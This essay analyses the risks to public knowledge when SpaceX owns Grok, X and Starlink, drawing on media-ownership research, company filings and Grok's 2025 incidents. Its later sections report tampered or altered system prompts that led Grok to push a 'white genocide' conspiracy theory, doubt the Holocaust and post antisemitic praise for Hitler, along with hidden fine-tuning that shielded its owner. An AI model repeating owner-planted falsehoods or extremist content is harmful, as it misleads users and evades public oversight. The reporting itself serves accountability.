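# When one owner controls an AI model, a social platform and a satellite network: the risk to public knowledge and the remedies

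## Why it matters who owns the channels people learn from

Media ownership is an old subject in law, economics and political theory. Most of what people know about public affairs reaches them through a newspaper, station or website that someone else owns, and the owner can affect what it carries. For most of the twentieth century, the debate concerned the press and broadcasting. It now also covers AI developers, social platforms and internet providers, which may do no reporting of their own. Since February 2026 one company, SpaceX, has owned the AI model Grok, the social platform X and the satellite network Starlink, and one person controls its votes. This combination may give its owner a power over what people come to believe that separate owners of the same assets would lack. Whether it does depends partly on what each asset, or layer, can do.

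### What each layer can do

A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at the time, writes a new reply to each question. Its developer shapes the replies through training and through the system prompt, the standing instructions the developer gives the model before any user's question. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) describes how such a model, when it sits on top of a search engine, takes over the user's job of opening documents and judging whether to trust them. The reply may cite its sources, but Mitra and colleagues think users are unlikely to follow the links diligently, and they worry that the skill of checking will fade with disuse. Many people already learn this way. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues,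 2026) says that models often replace search, and it cites an estimate that AI generated all or part of about 9% of US news articles.

Users write the posts on a social platform, but its recommender, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, determines which posts get read. Through the recommender, the owner can make one version of an event widely seen and another rarely seen without removing any posts.

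A network carries traffic that other people wrote, so its owner has coarser control over what people learn than the owner of a model or platform does. The network's owner decides who has service, where, and how good it is. The owner can also throttle a connection without cutting it off, which on a satellite network can include capping how fast a terminal may move and stay connected. These controls don't let the owner choose what people read, but the owner can use them to determine whether people in a region send or receive any news online.

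Epistemic power is the ability to influence what many people accept as fact. *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025) illustrates it with the name of a dog. Someone who wants you to know the name can tell you or show you the dog's passport, and someone who doesn't can withhold both and discourage others from telling you. Controlling which evidence reaches people is one form of this power, and it doesn't require lying. People can reason well from the evidence they receive and still reach the conclusion the channel's owner wanted.

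Narrative control is the ability to decide which account of events many people hear and how it is framed. After a refinery explosion, for example, it could determine whether people hear about an accident, sabotage or a failure of regulation, and whether they hear about the explosion at all on a busy day. Influence over whether they believe that two workers died or twenty is epistemic power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It also argues that power over facts spreads into other areas, because whoever holds data and knowledge gains market intelligence, a say in which evidence policymakers see, and even the information used for military targeting. The paper also treats some AI systems as actors in society alongside people, states and companies. The question of ownership doesn't depend on that claim, because an owner who can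 change a model's instructions has the power whether or not the model counts as an actor.

### Baker's case for many owners

On June 2, 2003, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, announced that it would relax its limits on media concentration. Nearly two million people, from both the left and the right, registered their opposition, and the commission largely ignored them. Congress then reversed part of the change, and a federal appeals court sent most of the rest back for reconsideration. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker agreed with the public but thought critics of concentration had too often stopped at listing who owned what. In *Media Concentration and Democracy* (2006), he set out to explain why concentrated ownership is a problem.

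Baker's case for dispersed media ownership starts from the vote. Democracies give each adult one vote because equal standing is part of self-government, even though equal votes don't make citizens equally influential. But people form opinions before they vote, and officials respond to public opinion between elections. In a large society, both processes run mostly through the mass media. Baker therefore argues that the same principle of equality should apply to the media, and that the best way to honour it is to spread ownership as widely as practical. Baker calls this a democratic distribution principle for communicative power and treats it as an end in itself, justified by its moral appeal without proof that concentrated owners do harm. Baker adds two practical reasons, which are that dispersed ownership gives democracy some protection against abuse and puts more outlets in the hands of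 people likely to prefer quality to profit.

Baker qualifies the principle by accepting that nobody can demand an equal audience, since a mass medium lets a few people speak to many. The aim is to keep any person or group from holding an inordinate share. Democracy also needs a common conversation that reaches the whole society, and a very large outlet may serve that better than many small ones. Baker therefore distinguishes an outlet from the firm that owns it. A newspaper or network might grow as large as its audience makes it, but the need for a common conversation is no reason for the same firm to own a second outlet. By this reasoning, a platform's size is less objectionable than its owner also owning another major source of answers.

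The principle doesn't depend on evidence, which is both a strength and a limit. Baker says it always gives a reason to oppose concentration, but never a conclusive one by itself. It counts against the merger of two honest small-town papers as well as against anything larger, so it doesn't show how much worse one combination is than another.

### The reply from readers and competition

Baker devoted two chapters to the view that concentrated ownership is not a real problem, either because there are already many owners and sources or because the market or the internet will supply what is needed. Economists argue more precisely that readers choose their outlets, so an owner who slants the news away from their taste loses them to a competitor. On this view, a conservative paper is conservative mainly because its readers are.

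In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro tested whether owners or readers drive the slant of US daily newspapers. They measured slant by comparing each newspaper's language with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress, then compared it with their estimate of the slant that would have earned the newspaper the most. Readers' preferences accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity explained far less. Much of the variation remains unexplained, but the finding counts against the view that owners dictate their newspapers' slant.

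Competition can also make suppression expensive. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, the economist Andrea Prat sketches a model in which a politician wants to bury a damaging story. Every outlet that could print it must receive something worth at least the revenue and prestige of the scoop. With one outlet the politician pays once; with ten independent outlets the bill may be out of reach. Prat adds a pattern across countries. Where the top five newspapers hold less than 75% of the audience, the most senior elected politician stays in office for about five years on average, and where they hold more, for over ten. (This is only a correlation, and long-serving leaders also have more time to get newspapers into friendly hands.)

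The competition argument therefore works only if there are several independent owners. As long as there are enough of them, it is a reason not to worry about any one owner's opinions, but it offers no reassurance if their number falls.

### What changed when Sinclair bought stations

Comparing newspapers with different owners doesn't show whether an owner shaped a paper or bought one that already suited them. Following the same outlet through a sale separates these explanations more cleanly. The political scientists Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain did this with local television. On September 1, 2017, the Sinclair Broadcast Group completed its purchase of Bonten Media Group. Sinclair has a conservative reputation and requires its stations to air certain centrally made segments. It gained 14 stations in 10 markets, and 10 of those stations, in 7 markets, produced their own news.

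Martin and McCrain collected weekday news transcripts from 743 stations between June and December 2017, about 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes each, and used a statistical model to sort them into 15 topics. They then subtracted the change in coverage at other stations in the same markets from the change at the purchased stations over the same months. This removes the effect of events that every newsroom in town covers, such as a hurricane or a scandal in Washington, and leaves a reasonable estimate of the new owner's effect.

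The purchased stations gave about three percentage points more of their airtime to national politics, roughly a quarter above the average level. Local politics lost about 1.5 points, against an average of 12.6. Martin and McCrain also scored the political slant of the national coverage by its similarity to speech in Congress, and found that it moved right by about one standard deviation of the spread between stations. The estimated audience loss was some 600 households per programme, against a median audience of about 25,000. That loss is too small to distinguish from zero, but the data rule out a gain of more than about 700. So Sinclair was probably not giving viewers something they had been missing, and most of them seem to have kept watching even though the newscast had changed.

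Politics doesn't account for all of this. The stations also gave more time to scandals around President Trump, which a purely partisan owner would have played down. National segments are also cheap, because one studio can make them for every market. And large owners don't all behave alike. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco, McCrain and colleagues, 2024) covers 216 station purchases by three chains. Sinclair cut coverage of local events and local politicians by around 10%, Nexstar raised it by a similar amount, and Gray made no significant difference. Viewers barely responded in any of the three cases.

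The later study also found that purchases did not measurably change whether people could identify their members of Congress. Martin and colleagues show separately that people know more about a representative whom local stations cover more, so they don't conclude that television is unimportant. They explain the result by pointing out that most markets have several stations with news, and that FCC rules generally keep one owner to one of the top four. A purchase therefore changes the news on one station, while most people in the area watch the others. If this explanation is right, the rules against concentration are part of the reason the purchases didn't measurably reduce this knowledge.

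Bundling may explain why this result differs from the newspaper study, where owners mattered so little. Martin and McCrain point out that viewers get politics together with weather, sport and crime, so a change in the politics alone may not drive them away. Chatbots and social feeds are also bundles, since people open them for things like fixing a spreadsheet or following football. Their users would probably tolerate a fair amount of political slant before leaving, though neither study tested that.

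### Prat's measure of media power

The Sinclair case shows that an owner can change the news, but not how much influence an owner could gain by doing so. *Media Power* (Prat 2015; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2018) examines the upper limit of that influence. It measures a media organisation's power by how far its slanted reporting can lead people to vote for a candidate they would have rejected if the news had been unbiased. Because nobody can observe in advance how voters would react to attempted manipulation, the paper calculates the worst case.

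The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The owner cares only about getting one candidate elected, not about profit or reputation. The owner's outlets always have enough true items that favour the candidate, and can leave out the rest. Every other outlet is honest, but voters don't suspect the bias, can't see how much an outlet left out, and don't switch to another one.

The key quantity is attention share, the fraction of a person's news that comes from one owner's outlets. If a voter follows four sources and the owner has one of them, the share for that voter is a quarter. The owner's overall share, *a*, is the average across all voters. Unlike market share, it depends on what else the audience follows, so a channel that is the only source for half the population is far more dangerous on this measure than one with an equally large audience that also follows other sources.

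In the simplest version each voter remembers a single news item. Call the candidates A and B, let the owner favour A, and let B's quality be a number σ between 0 and 1, with A's quality 1 − σ. With probability *a* the remembered item comes from the owner and favours A. With probability 1 − *a* it comes from an honest outlet, and then it favours B with probability σ. B's share of the vote is therefore (1 − *a*)σ, and A can win as long as this is no more than one half, which means as long as σ is no more than 1 / (2(1 − *a*)). Prat's index is the largest gap in quality, 2σ − 1, that the owner can overcome:

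power = min(1, *a* / (1 − *a*))

An owner with 25% of attention has an index of 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. The owner can then get candidate A elected even if B's quality is as high as two thirds, against one third for A. At a 50% share of attention, the index reaches 1 and the owner can get any candidate elected.

In Prat's worked example, one of the newspapers and one of the websites each hold 15% of attention, giving each an index of 0.176. Under one owner they would hold 30%, and the index would be 0.429, more than the two separate figures combined. This is the simplest sense in which joint ownership could create power. But Prat notes that two independent owners who want the same candidate to win can be treated as one, while two who want opposite candidates partly cancel out. The extra power therefore comes from outlets pursuing the same goal, and joint ownership is one unusually reliable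 way to make that happen.

Using 2012 US survey data, Prat found that in this simplest version News Corp, which then owned Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, could have overturned a 22-point gap in the vote. The index roughly doubles if each group of voters remembers the amount of news that best suits the owner. Both results are upper limits, probably far above the real effect. When Prat replaced the worst-case voters with estimates from real episodes, in which about 91% of voters are immune to media influence, News Corp had a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election.

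The index is useful but incomplete for the three layers. It can be applied to a feed because, as Prat notes, an aggregator free to adjust its algorithm can bias what people see as much as any news source can. However, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay urges great caution in comparing such shares, since users and their contacts also help choose what appears. The index could be applied to a chatbot in the same way, given data on how much news people get from one. A satellite network that produces no news has an attention share of zero and therefore no power on this index, so the index does not capture any influence that Starlink gives its owner.

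Shares of news attention have already mattered in one merger. In 2017 Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox sought to acquire the European broadcaster Sky, while the Murdoch company News Corp owned two British newspapers. The European Commission cleared the deal on competition grounds. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority then considered whether the deal would leave enough different people in control of the news. It estimated that Sky had about 6% of the country's news attention and News Corp about 3%, found that the deal might be expected to harm the public interest, and recommended allowing it only if Fox divested Sky News. The deal never closed. Ordinary merger review focuses mainly on prices, but a newspaper and a television channel barely compete on price, and a chatbot, a social media feed and a satellite subscription compete even less.

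### When common ownership adds a risk

A risk is specific to combined ownership only if it would be absent, or smaller, with the same assets under separate owners. An owner who tells a chatbot to flatter a politician does the same damage with or without a satellite network. That risk may be serious, but combined ownership didn't cause it, and breaking up the company wouldn't remove it. Combined ownership could create or increase a risk in three ways: people could lose a cross-check between sources, a slant could feed back from one layer to another, or the owner could use one layer as leverage to benefit another.

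An owner can use one business as leverage for another. Prat gives the example of a car manufacturer who also owns a newspaper and trades friendly coverage for import tariffs. The owner of a network on which a government depends could hint that service might suffer if the government regulates the owner's platform. A company that owned only the network would have little reason to take that risk. Mitra and colleagues warn that others, such as autocratic governments, could also abuse concentrated control, even where the owners themselves behave accountably. In terms of Prat's bribery model, an official who wants favours involving a chatbot, a feed and a network needs only one bargain if they share an owner, instead of three if they have separate owners.

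A platform's posts can serve as training material or search results for an AI model. The model's answers can return to the platform as posts and replies, and people's reactions to them become new material for the model. An error or slant that enters at either point may then last longer and appear to have more support than it does. Common ownership accounts for only part of this risk, because separate companies can build much the same feedback loop by contract, with a platform licensing its posts to an unrelated developer. Common ownership removes the second company, which has its own reputation to protect and might object or pull out.

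The Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares Alice, who gets her news from ten sources, with Bob, who uses only one of them. If that source tries to mislead them, Alice has a chance of noticing because she can check it against the other nine. But those nine help her only if they don't get the same stories wrong at the same time.

Here is an illustration, with invented figures. Somebody sees a story in a feed and asks a chatbot whether it is true. On any given story, each of the two carries a slanted account with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between them: 0 if a slant in one says nothing about the other, and 1 if they are always slanted together. The probability that both are slanted is

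*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from whatever the two have in common. With *p* = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Correlation *r* | Both slanted | Only one slanted | Neither slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |

Each channel is slanted on a fifth of stories in every row. As *r* rises, the person meets some slant less often, on 36% of stories in the top row and 20% in the bottom one, but checking the feed against the chatbot is less likely to reveal it. With no correlation, the chatbot gives a straight answer on four out of five stories that the feed slants. With full correlation it slants all of them too, and its agreement looks like confirmation. This calculation is simplified. In particular, two independent slants may point in opposite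 directions, so the 0.04 somewhat overstates how often separate owners would mislead a person the same way.

An owner who gives both products the same instructions raises *r*, but shared sources can raise it too. Models trained on much the same data may repeat the same mistakes whoever owns them, and a feed and a chatbot that both draw on one faulty news report will both be wrong about it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mention research suggesting that different language models converge on similar internal representations, but say it leaves open how later training affects outward behaviour. The distinctive risk of common ownership therefore depends on how much it raises *r* beyond what it would be under separate owners. If shared sources had already brought the correlation to 0.5 under separate owners, a common owner could raise the chance of a double slant from 0.12 to at most 0.20 without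 making either product worse. An owner who left the two alone, or whose chatbot regularly corrected the feed, would not add to the risk.

This formula does not include the satellite network, but the network can change who is in Alice's position. Where one company provides the only working internet connection, cutting it off removes the feed, the chatbot and every other online source at once. People are left with whatever still reaches them by radio, in print or by word of mouth.

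## SpaceX: a satellite network, X and Grok under one owner

Elon Musk founded SpaceX as a rocket company in 2002 and still runs it. For most of its history, it had little to do with what people read. It launched its first Starlink satellites in 2019 and opened the internet service to customers a year later, mainly for rural and remote places where cables cost too much to lay. X and Grok started outside the company. Musk bought the social platform Twitter for about $44 billion in October 2022 and later renamed it X. In 2023 he founded an AI developer, xAI, which released the first version of Grok that November.

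xAI acquired X on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus for its share offering that June. The filing treats both mergers as deals between companies under common control. Musk already ran a satellite network and a social platform by the end of 2022, and an AI developer from 2023, so any risk that needs only one person in charge of all three is older than the merged company.

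The 2026 merger mainly changed whose money is at stake. Before it, risking Starlink's business to help X would have hurt SpaceX shareholders who owned no part of X, and they would have had reason to complain. Every SpaceX shareholder now owns part of the satellite network, X and Grok, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. That makes it easier to justify using one as leverage for another, though it doesn't show that anyone has done so.

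### Who could overrule Musk

SpaceX now has two classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and class B shares carry ten. Based on the share counts in the prospectus, Musk held about 83.2% of the votes just before the offering. SpaceX said he would hold about 82.4% afterwards, or 82.3% if the banks used their option to sell extra shares. He holds that majority with roughly 46% of the shares. Some of his are restricted shares, which become fully his only if he and the company meet certain conditions, but he can already vote them.

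The offering hardly diluted Musk's voting power because the new shares carry less than 1% of the votes. SpaceX planned to sell about 556 million of these class A shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion.

The class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves, and all shareholders together elect the rest. Musk holds 91.6% of the class B shares and most of the combined vote, so he can choose every director. He could also keep control after selling most of his stake. A class B share normally turns into a class A share when its holder sells it, so Musk's sales would reduce the number of class B shares. If the other class B holders kept theirs, he would need about 477 million of his own, less than 4% of the company, to keep choosing a majority of the board.

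Under Nasdaq rules, a company with a controlling shareholder doesn't need a mostly independent board or independent committees for pay and nominations. SpaceX told investors that it intended to use such exemptions. It must still have an independent audit committee, but that committee oversees the accounts and has no particular role in what X promotes or what Grok answers. The company's bylaws also restrict where and how shareholders can sue, and require arbitration for some claims. Shareholders who dislike how Musk runs the satellite network, X or Grok can sell their shares, but they can't outvote him. Anyone else who wants to stop him has to do it from outside, as a regulator, court, lender, customer or employee.

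### How many people each layer reaches

SpaceX counts its users differently for different layers. For Starlink, it counts service lines, so a family of five with one dish is one subscriber. On March 31, 2026, Starlink had about 10.3 million subscribers in 164 countries, territories and other markets. That count leaves out customers with contracts negotiated through the sales team, as a large airline or a government might have. The number of people who use Starlink is therefore well above the number of subscribers. Fortune (2026) reported 12 million subscribers at the end of June, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported another 1.6 million consumer subscribers in the third quarter. If both figures use the same definition, the total at the end of September was about 13.6 million.

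X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users on March 31. That includes anyone with a registered account who opened either product at least once in 30 days, and SpaceX tries to avoid double-counting people who use both. Of the 550 million, 117 million (about one in five) used Grok's AI features, up from 89 million three months earlier.

The prospectus also gives a larger figure, 1.3 billion accounts active over the previous year, but this is a poor guide to how many people X and Grok reach. It includes accounts that logged in only once in those twelve months, and may include bots, spam and fake accounts.

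None of these counts measures attention share. Someone who opened X once in March to watch a football clip counts the same as someone who reads it all day and gets no other news.

### What joins the layers

The closest link is between X and Grok. SpaceX calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI products. X gives Grok a continuous stream of about 350 million posts a day, and it puts Grok in front of people who came to read posts and might never have looked for a chatbot.

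SpaceX presents the stream as access to "human discourse", but its definition of daily posts covers original posts, replies, reposts and Grok's interactions with users, and may include posts written by AI or published by AI-run accounts. Some of what Grok reads on X may therefore be its own writing, which could create a feedback loop between Grok and X. The definition doesn't show how much of the stream is AI-generated.

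Data can also pass from Starlink to the AI business. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Starlink had changed its privacy policy to allow it to train AI models on customers' data unless they opt out. The change doesn't show that Grok has been trained on their data. Billing records and support messages would add little to what Grok gets from X, but a record of which sites customers visit would reveal far more about what they read and believe.

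The third link is money. In *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, The Next Web says Starlink funds everything else. Starlink was the profitable part of the company until the summer of 2026. The table gives the results in billions of dollars. "Connectivity" is mostly Starlink, "AI" includes X as well as Grok and the data centres, and the last column is the company's operating result minus that of connectivity.

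| Period | Connectivity revenue | Connectivity operating profit | AI revenue | AI and rockets, operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 | −7.0 |
| January–March 2026 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −3.1 |
| April–June 2026 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | −1.8 |
| July–September 2026 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 7.6 | +0.4 |

Starlink's profits, however, were never enough to pay for the AI business. Adjusted earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs) minus capital spending give a rough measure of the cash each business produced or used. By this measure, connectivity produced about $3 billion in 2025 and AI used about $14 billion. Lenders and investors must have supplied most of the difference. The gap has since grown. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports third-quarter capital spending on AI that was about seven times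 Starlink's operating profit that quarter. In *SpaceX Q3 2026*, Boucher (2026) reports that the company's finance chief expected total capital spending to roughly double in the fourth quarter, to between $35 billion and $40 billion.

The pooled finances make the risk of losing customers a weaker deterrent to slanting the news. If X lost a tenth of its audience to a slanted feed, the damage would be hard to find in SpaceX's results, because the accounts report X on the same line as Grok and a fast-growing business in renting out computers. The same loss would matter much more to a company that owned only X. But Musk owned X for more than two years before either merger, and a very rich owner can absorb losses without a satellite business.

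### Renting computers to rivals

The jump in AI revenue during 2026 came largely from renting computing capacity to other companies, some of them Grok's competitors. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about 325,000 Nvidia processors at data centres in and around Memphis. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. The full rate is $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the AI business's revenue in the third quarter. Gerut lists Google as another company leasing capacity.

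The contract doesn't give SpaceX a say in how Claude answers questions, and Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data. But after the first three months either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX told investors that the arrangement lets it take back capacity for its own projects if it needs to. An owner who wanted to hurt a competing source of answers could use that clause to make it slower or more expensive for a while.

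Carrying out the threat would be costly. The Next Web reported that one unnamed customer, apparently Anthropic, supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter, when most of the contract hadn't yet reached its full price. SpaceX and this customer depend on each other, and for now SpaceX has a strong financial reason to want a rival of Grok to do well.

### Starlink on ordinary phones

Starlink needs a dish, which limits how many people it can reach, but Starlink Mobile's satellites connect directly to ordinary phones. As of March 31, 2026, about 650 of these satellites provided text messages, light data and calls through apps such as WhatsApp. About 7.4 million devices used the service each month, in around 30 countries. SpaceX sells it through some 30 mobile operators, including T-Mobile in the United States and Kyivstar in Ukraine. About 1.9 billion people live in these operators'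 territory, and the number of devices in use equals only 0.4% of that population.

SpaceX plans to turn this from a backup for dead zones into something closer to a full mobile network. It expects to begin launching a second generation of mobile satellites in 2027, with broadband data and support for 5G. It has also been buying the radio frequencies such a network needs. In October 2026 it agreed to buy a set of 800-megahertz licences from the investment firm Grain Management. These frequencies should help the signal reach phones indoors. Gerut cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that put the price of the licences at $8 billion. The US Federal Communications Commission still has to approve the sale.

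For now, SpaceX usually reaches phone users through a mobile operator. The operator pays SpaceX a fee and typically offers the satellite link as an extra, while its own masts carry most of the traffic. If SpaceX switched off the link, most customers would lose coverage only in remote places. A satellite service that replaced the masts would remove that protection and could give its owner far more power over what people can read. Musk told analysts in August that it was "not out of the question" that Starlink would one day deliver most of the world's internet, according to Fortune. The new satellites depend on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, and the company warned investors that delays to Starship would also delay the mobile service.

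### SpaceX's case for integration

SpaceX builds its own satellites, launches them on its own rockets and trains Grok in its own data centres. It argues that this makes its work faster and cheaper, because it doesn't wait for suppliers or pay their margins. For the same reasons, it wants to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant, and use Starlink to carry their answers to people on the ground. This is the largest planned link between the satellite network and the AI business. SpaceX expects to begin launching the orbital data centres as early as 2028, but it lists orbital computing among the projects that may never become commercially viable.

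The claim most relevant to public knowledge is that integration makes Grok more truthful. SpaceX calls Grok a "truth-seeking" model and defines truth seeking as pursuing what is objectively true, based on evidence, logic and data. It believes live access to X helps because the posts keep Grok up to date and expose it to many points of view.

The first half of this is plausible. In the first hour after an earthquake or a coup, a model that can read eyewitness posts has information that a model without them lacks. But it also takes in the false reports that circulate in that hour, and access to recent posts doesn't help it tell which are true. The prospectus supports its description of Grok with a good score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written by experts. That score is evidence of scientific reasoning, but very weak evidence of how Grok handles a disputed election or a war,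 where Musk may have strong opinions. SpaceX itself tells investors that the values and design choices of a model's creators influence how accurate its answers are. The history of Grok's instructions can help settle whether Musk's opinions have affected its answers.

The benefit may also be possible without a common owner. X could license its posts to several AI developers, whose models would then be as well informed about breaking news as Grok. SpaceX describes its access to the posts as proprietary and says it sets Grok apart from competitors. That exclusivity is valuable to SpaceX's shareholders, but the public would learn more from several well-informed models than from one.

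Starlink's contribution is easier to defend. A village with its first fast connection can reach thousands of news sources, most of them unconnected to Musk. That probably weakens whoever runs the local radio station, who now has a smaller share of people's attention. This wider access is a large gain for public knowledge, and it would be just as large if SpaceX owned neither X nor Grok.

### How dominant the layers are

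The combination is less worrying than it would be if Musk held a leading position in all three layers, because Grok's 117 million monthly users are a small part of the chatbot market. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. Grok's figure is more recent than either and includes people who used Grok only as a feature of X.

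Grok isn't ahead on quality either. SpaceX calls it one of the world's most advanced frontier models, but Musk admitted in November 2026 that Grok 4.8 trailed a rival. People who want the best answers therefore have a reason to go elsewhere, at least for now, but someone already scrolling through X may ask Grok anyway because it is convenient.

X is a significant source of news but far from the largest. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey of 48 markets, 12% of people said they used X for news in a given week, compared with 36% for Facebook and 30% for YouTube. Only 7% used any AI chatbot for news.

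Prat's index gives a rough estimate of the owner's possible influence. If the people who use X for news get half their news there, which is probably an overestimate, X's attention share would be 6% and the index would be 0.06 / 0.94, or about 0.064. In the worst case, the owner could overcome a gap of about six points between two candidates. Grok would add very little. If a tenth of the people who get news from chatbots used Grok, they would be less than 1% of the population.

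Six points is still enough to decide many elections. The average also hides variation, since X's share is higher in some countries than in others. The index leaves out indirect influence, such as when a newspaper picks up a story because it was popular on X. A small average share can also include people who depend on X and Grok for nearly everything. For them, losing an independent check is as serious as it would be if everyone else depended on X and Grok too.

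Starlink's share of the world's internet users is smaller still. If each of its roughly 13.6 million lines served four people, it would have about 54 million users, less than 1% of the six billion people the International Telecommunication Union estimated were online in 2025. The number with no other connection must be lower, because SpaceX also sells Starlink in cities that have cable, and many businesses buy it first as a backup. The number of people who depend on all three layers at once can't be larger than the number who use Starlink.

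But a world average is the wrong measure, because Starlink's owner can cut off one place and leave the rest alone. Starlink matters most where the alternatives are missing or broken, such as on remote islands, at sea, after a hurricane or near the front line in Ukraine. A few thousand terminals in such a place can carry most of the news that goes in or out. SpaceX says that Starlink is the only fast-response network available everywhere on Earth, and its satellites make up about three quarters of all active manoeuvrable satellites. Competitors may need SpaceX's help to catch up, because it has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023. Its launch customers include Eutelsat and OneWeb, which sell satellite internet themselves.

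## Grok and Grokipedia: how an owner can steer an AI model's answers

Grok's repeated public failures since early 2025 show how an owner's views can get into a model and how often attempts to steer one have unintended results.

### Where an owner can act

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. If that collection holds more posts from X and fewer newspaper articles, the model picks up different facts and phrases. Choosing the text is a slow and imprecise way to steer a model's answers, because retraining can take months and nobody can predict how it will change the answer to a particular question. It is also the hardest way to detect from outside. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI had not released a system card when Grok 4 came out in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely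 publish these documents to describe a model's training and tests.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, in which the developer rewards the kind of reply it wants. It can be precise enough to make a model hedge about one person, and outsiders see only the resulting answers. xAI may have used it on Grok, which in early 2025 was naming Musk and Donald Trump among the leading sources of misinformation on X until those answers suddenly softened. xAI admitted that its system prompt had shielded the two men and blamed a former OpenAI employee. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the answers stayed soft after the company removed the instruction. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other hidden adjustment. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when asked to be more open about such methods.

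The system prompt is much quicker to change. An employee can rewrite a sentence in a minute, and the new version can reach every user at once. Outsiders can read the prompt if the developer publishes it or the model repeats it on request. The programmer Willison (2025) found in *Grok* that Grok 4 did repeat its prompt. But a published prompt may leave out some of what the model receives. In October 2026 the research group Convovo sent questions to Grok 4.7 through its API, the connection that software developers use, without adding a system prompt. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that each request still carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words), which Convovo could neither read nor remove.

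A chatbot relies on search to answer questions about current events. It writes queries, retrieves pages or posts, and bases its reply on them. The owner can decide which sources the search covers and how it ranks them. Grok can search X, so a change in which posts are easy to find there could also change Grok's answers. Outsiders can check the sources that a reply cites, and Grok 4 showed users a log of its searches, but neither shows which sources the search tool left out.

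### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

On May 14, 2025, people who asked Grok about ordinary things on X began to get replies about South Africa. One user asked about a picture of a dog and received a long account of alleged killings of white farmers. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked for a shortstop's statistics and Grok turned to the same subject. The idea of a "white genocide" in South Africa is a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk, who was born there, has repeatedly amplified. When users complained, Grok apologised and then often went straight back to the subject.

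Aric Toler, a reporter at the *New York Times*, documented the pattern that day, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone had changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had bypassed the usual review (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). The company restored the old prompt, promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The altered prompt never became public (Kröger and Barkett, *Don't Change My View*, 2025), so outsiders can't compare it with xAI's description.

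If xAI's account is right, Musk didn't order this change. But one person with access was able to put a political claim in front of X's users overnight, and an owner who wanted to do the same wouldn't have to evade a review. People noticed quickly because the instruction also affected answers to unrelated questions. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, the replies would have looked like ordinary answers, and the change might have lasted for weeks.

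The instruction may also have affected answers its writer did not mean to change. On May 15 Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. Grok said its temporary prompt had told it to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, though a model's description of its own prompt is weak evidence. The Decoder thinks Grok may have applied that instruction to the Holocaust too. By May 21 Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

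### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how xAI added a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims to the chatbot's published prompt over the July 4 weekend. The new instructions also told Grok to assume that some media information was biased. Musk had complained that the chatbot was "parroting legacy media". Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had recently told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

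According to Maginative, xAI updated some of the code that feeds into Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. For the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The posts were public, so people could see the problem without an investigation. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the line about political incorrectness on July 8. That evening Grok's account on X stopped posting, although people could still use the chatbot privately.

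xAI apologised at the end of the week and blamed "deprecated code", meaning old code that it should no longer have been using. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its statement that the code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. On this account Grok was picking up the content of posts on X and sending it back to X under its own name. This is a crude case of the feedback loop between a platform and a model.

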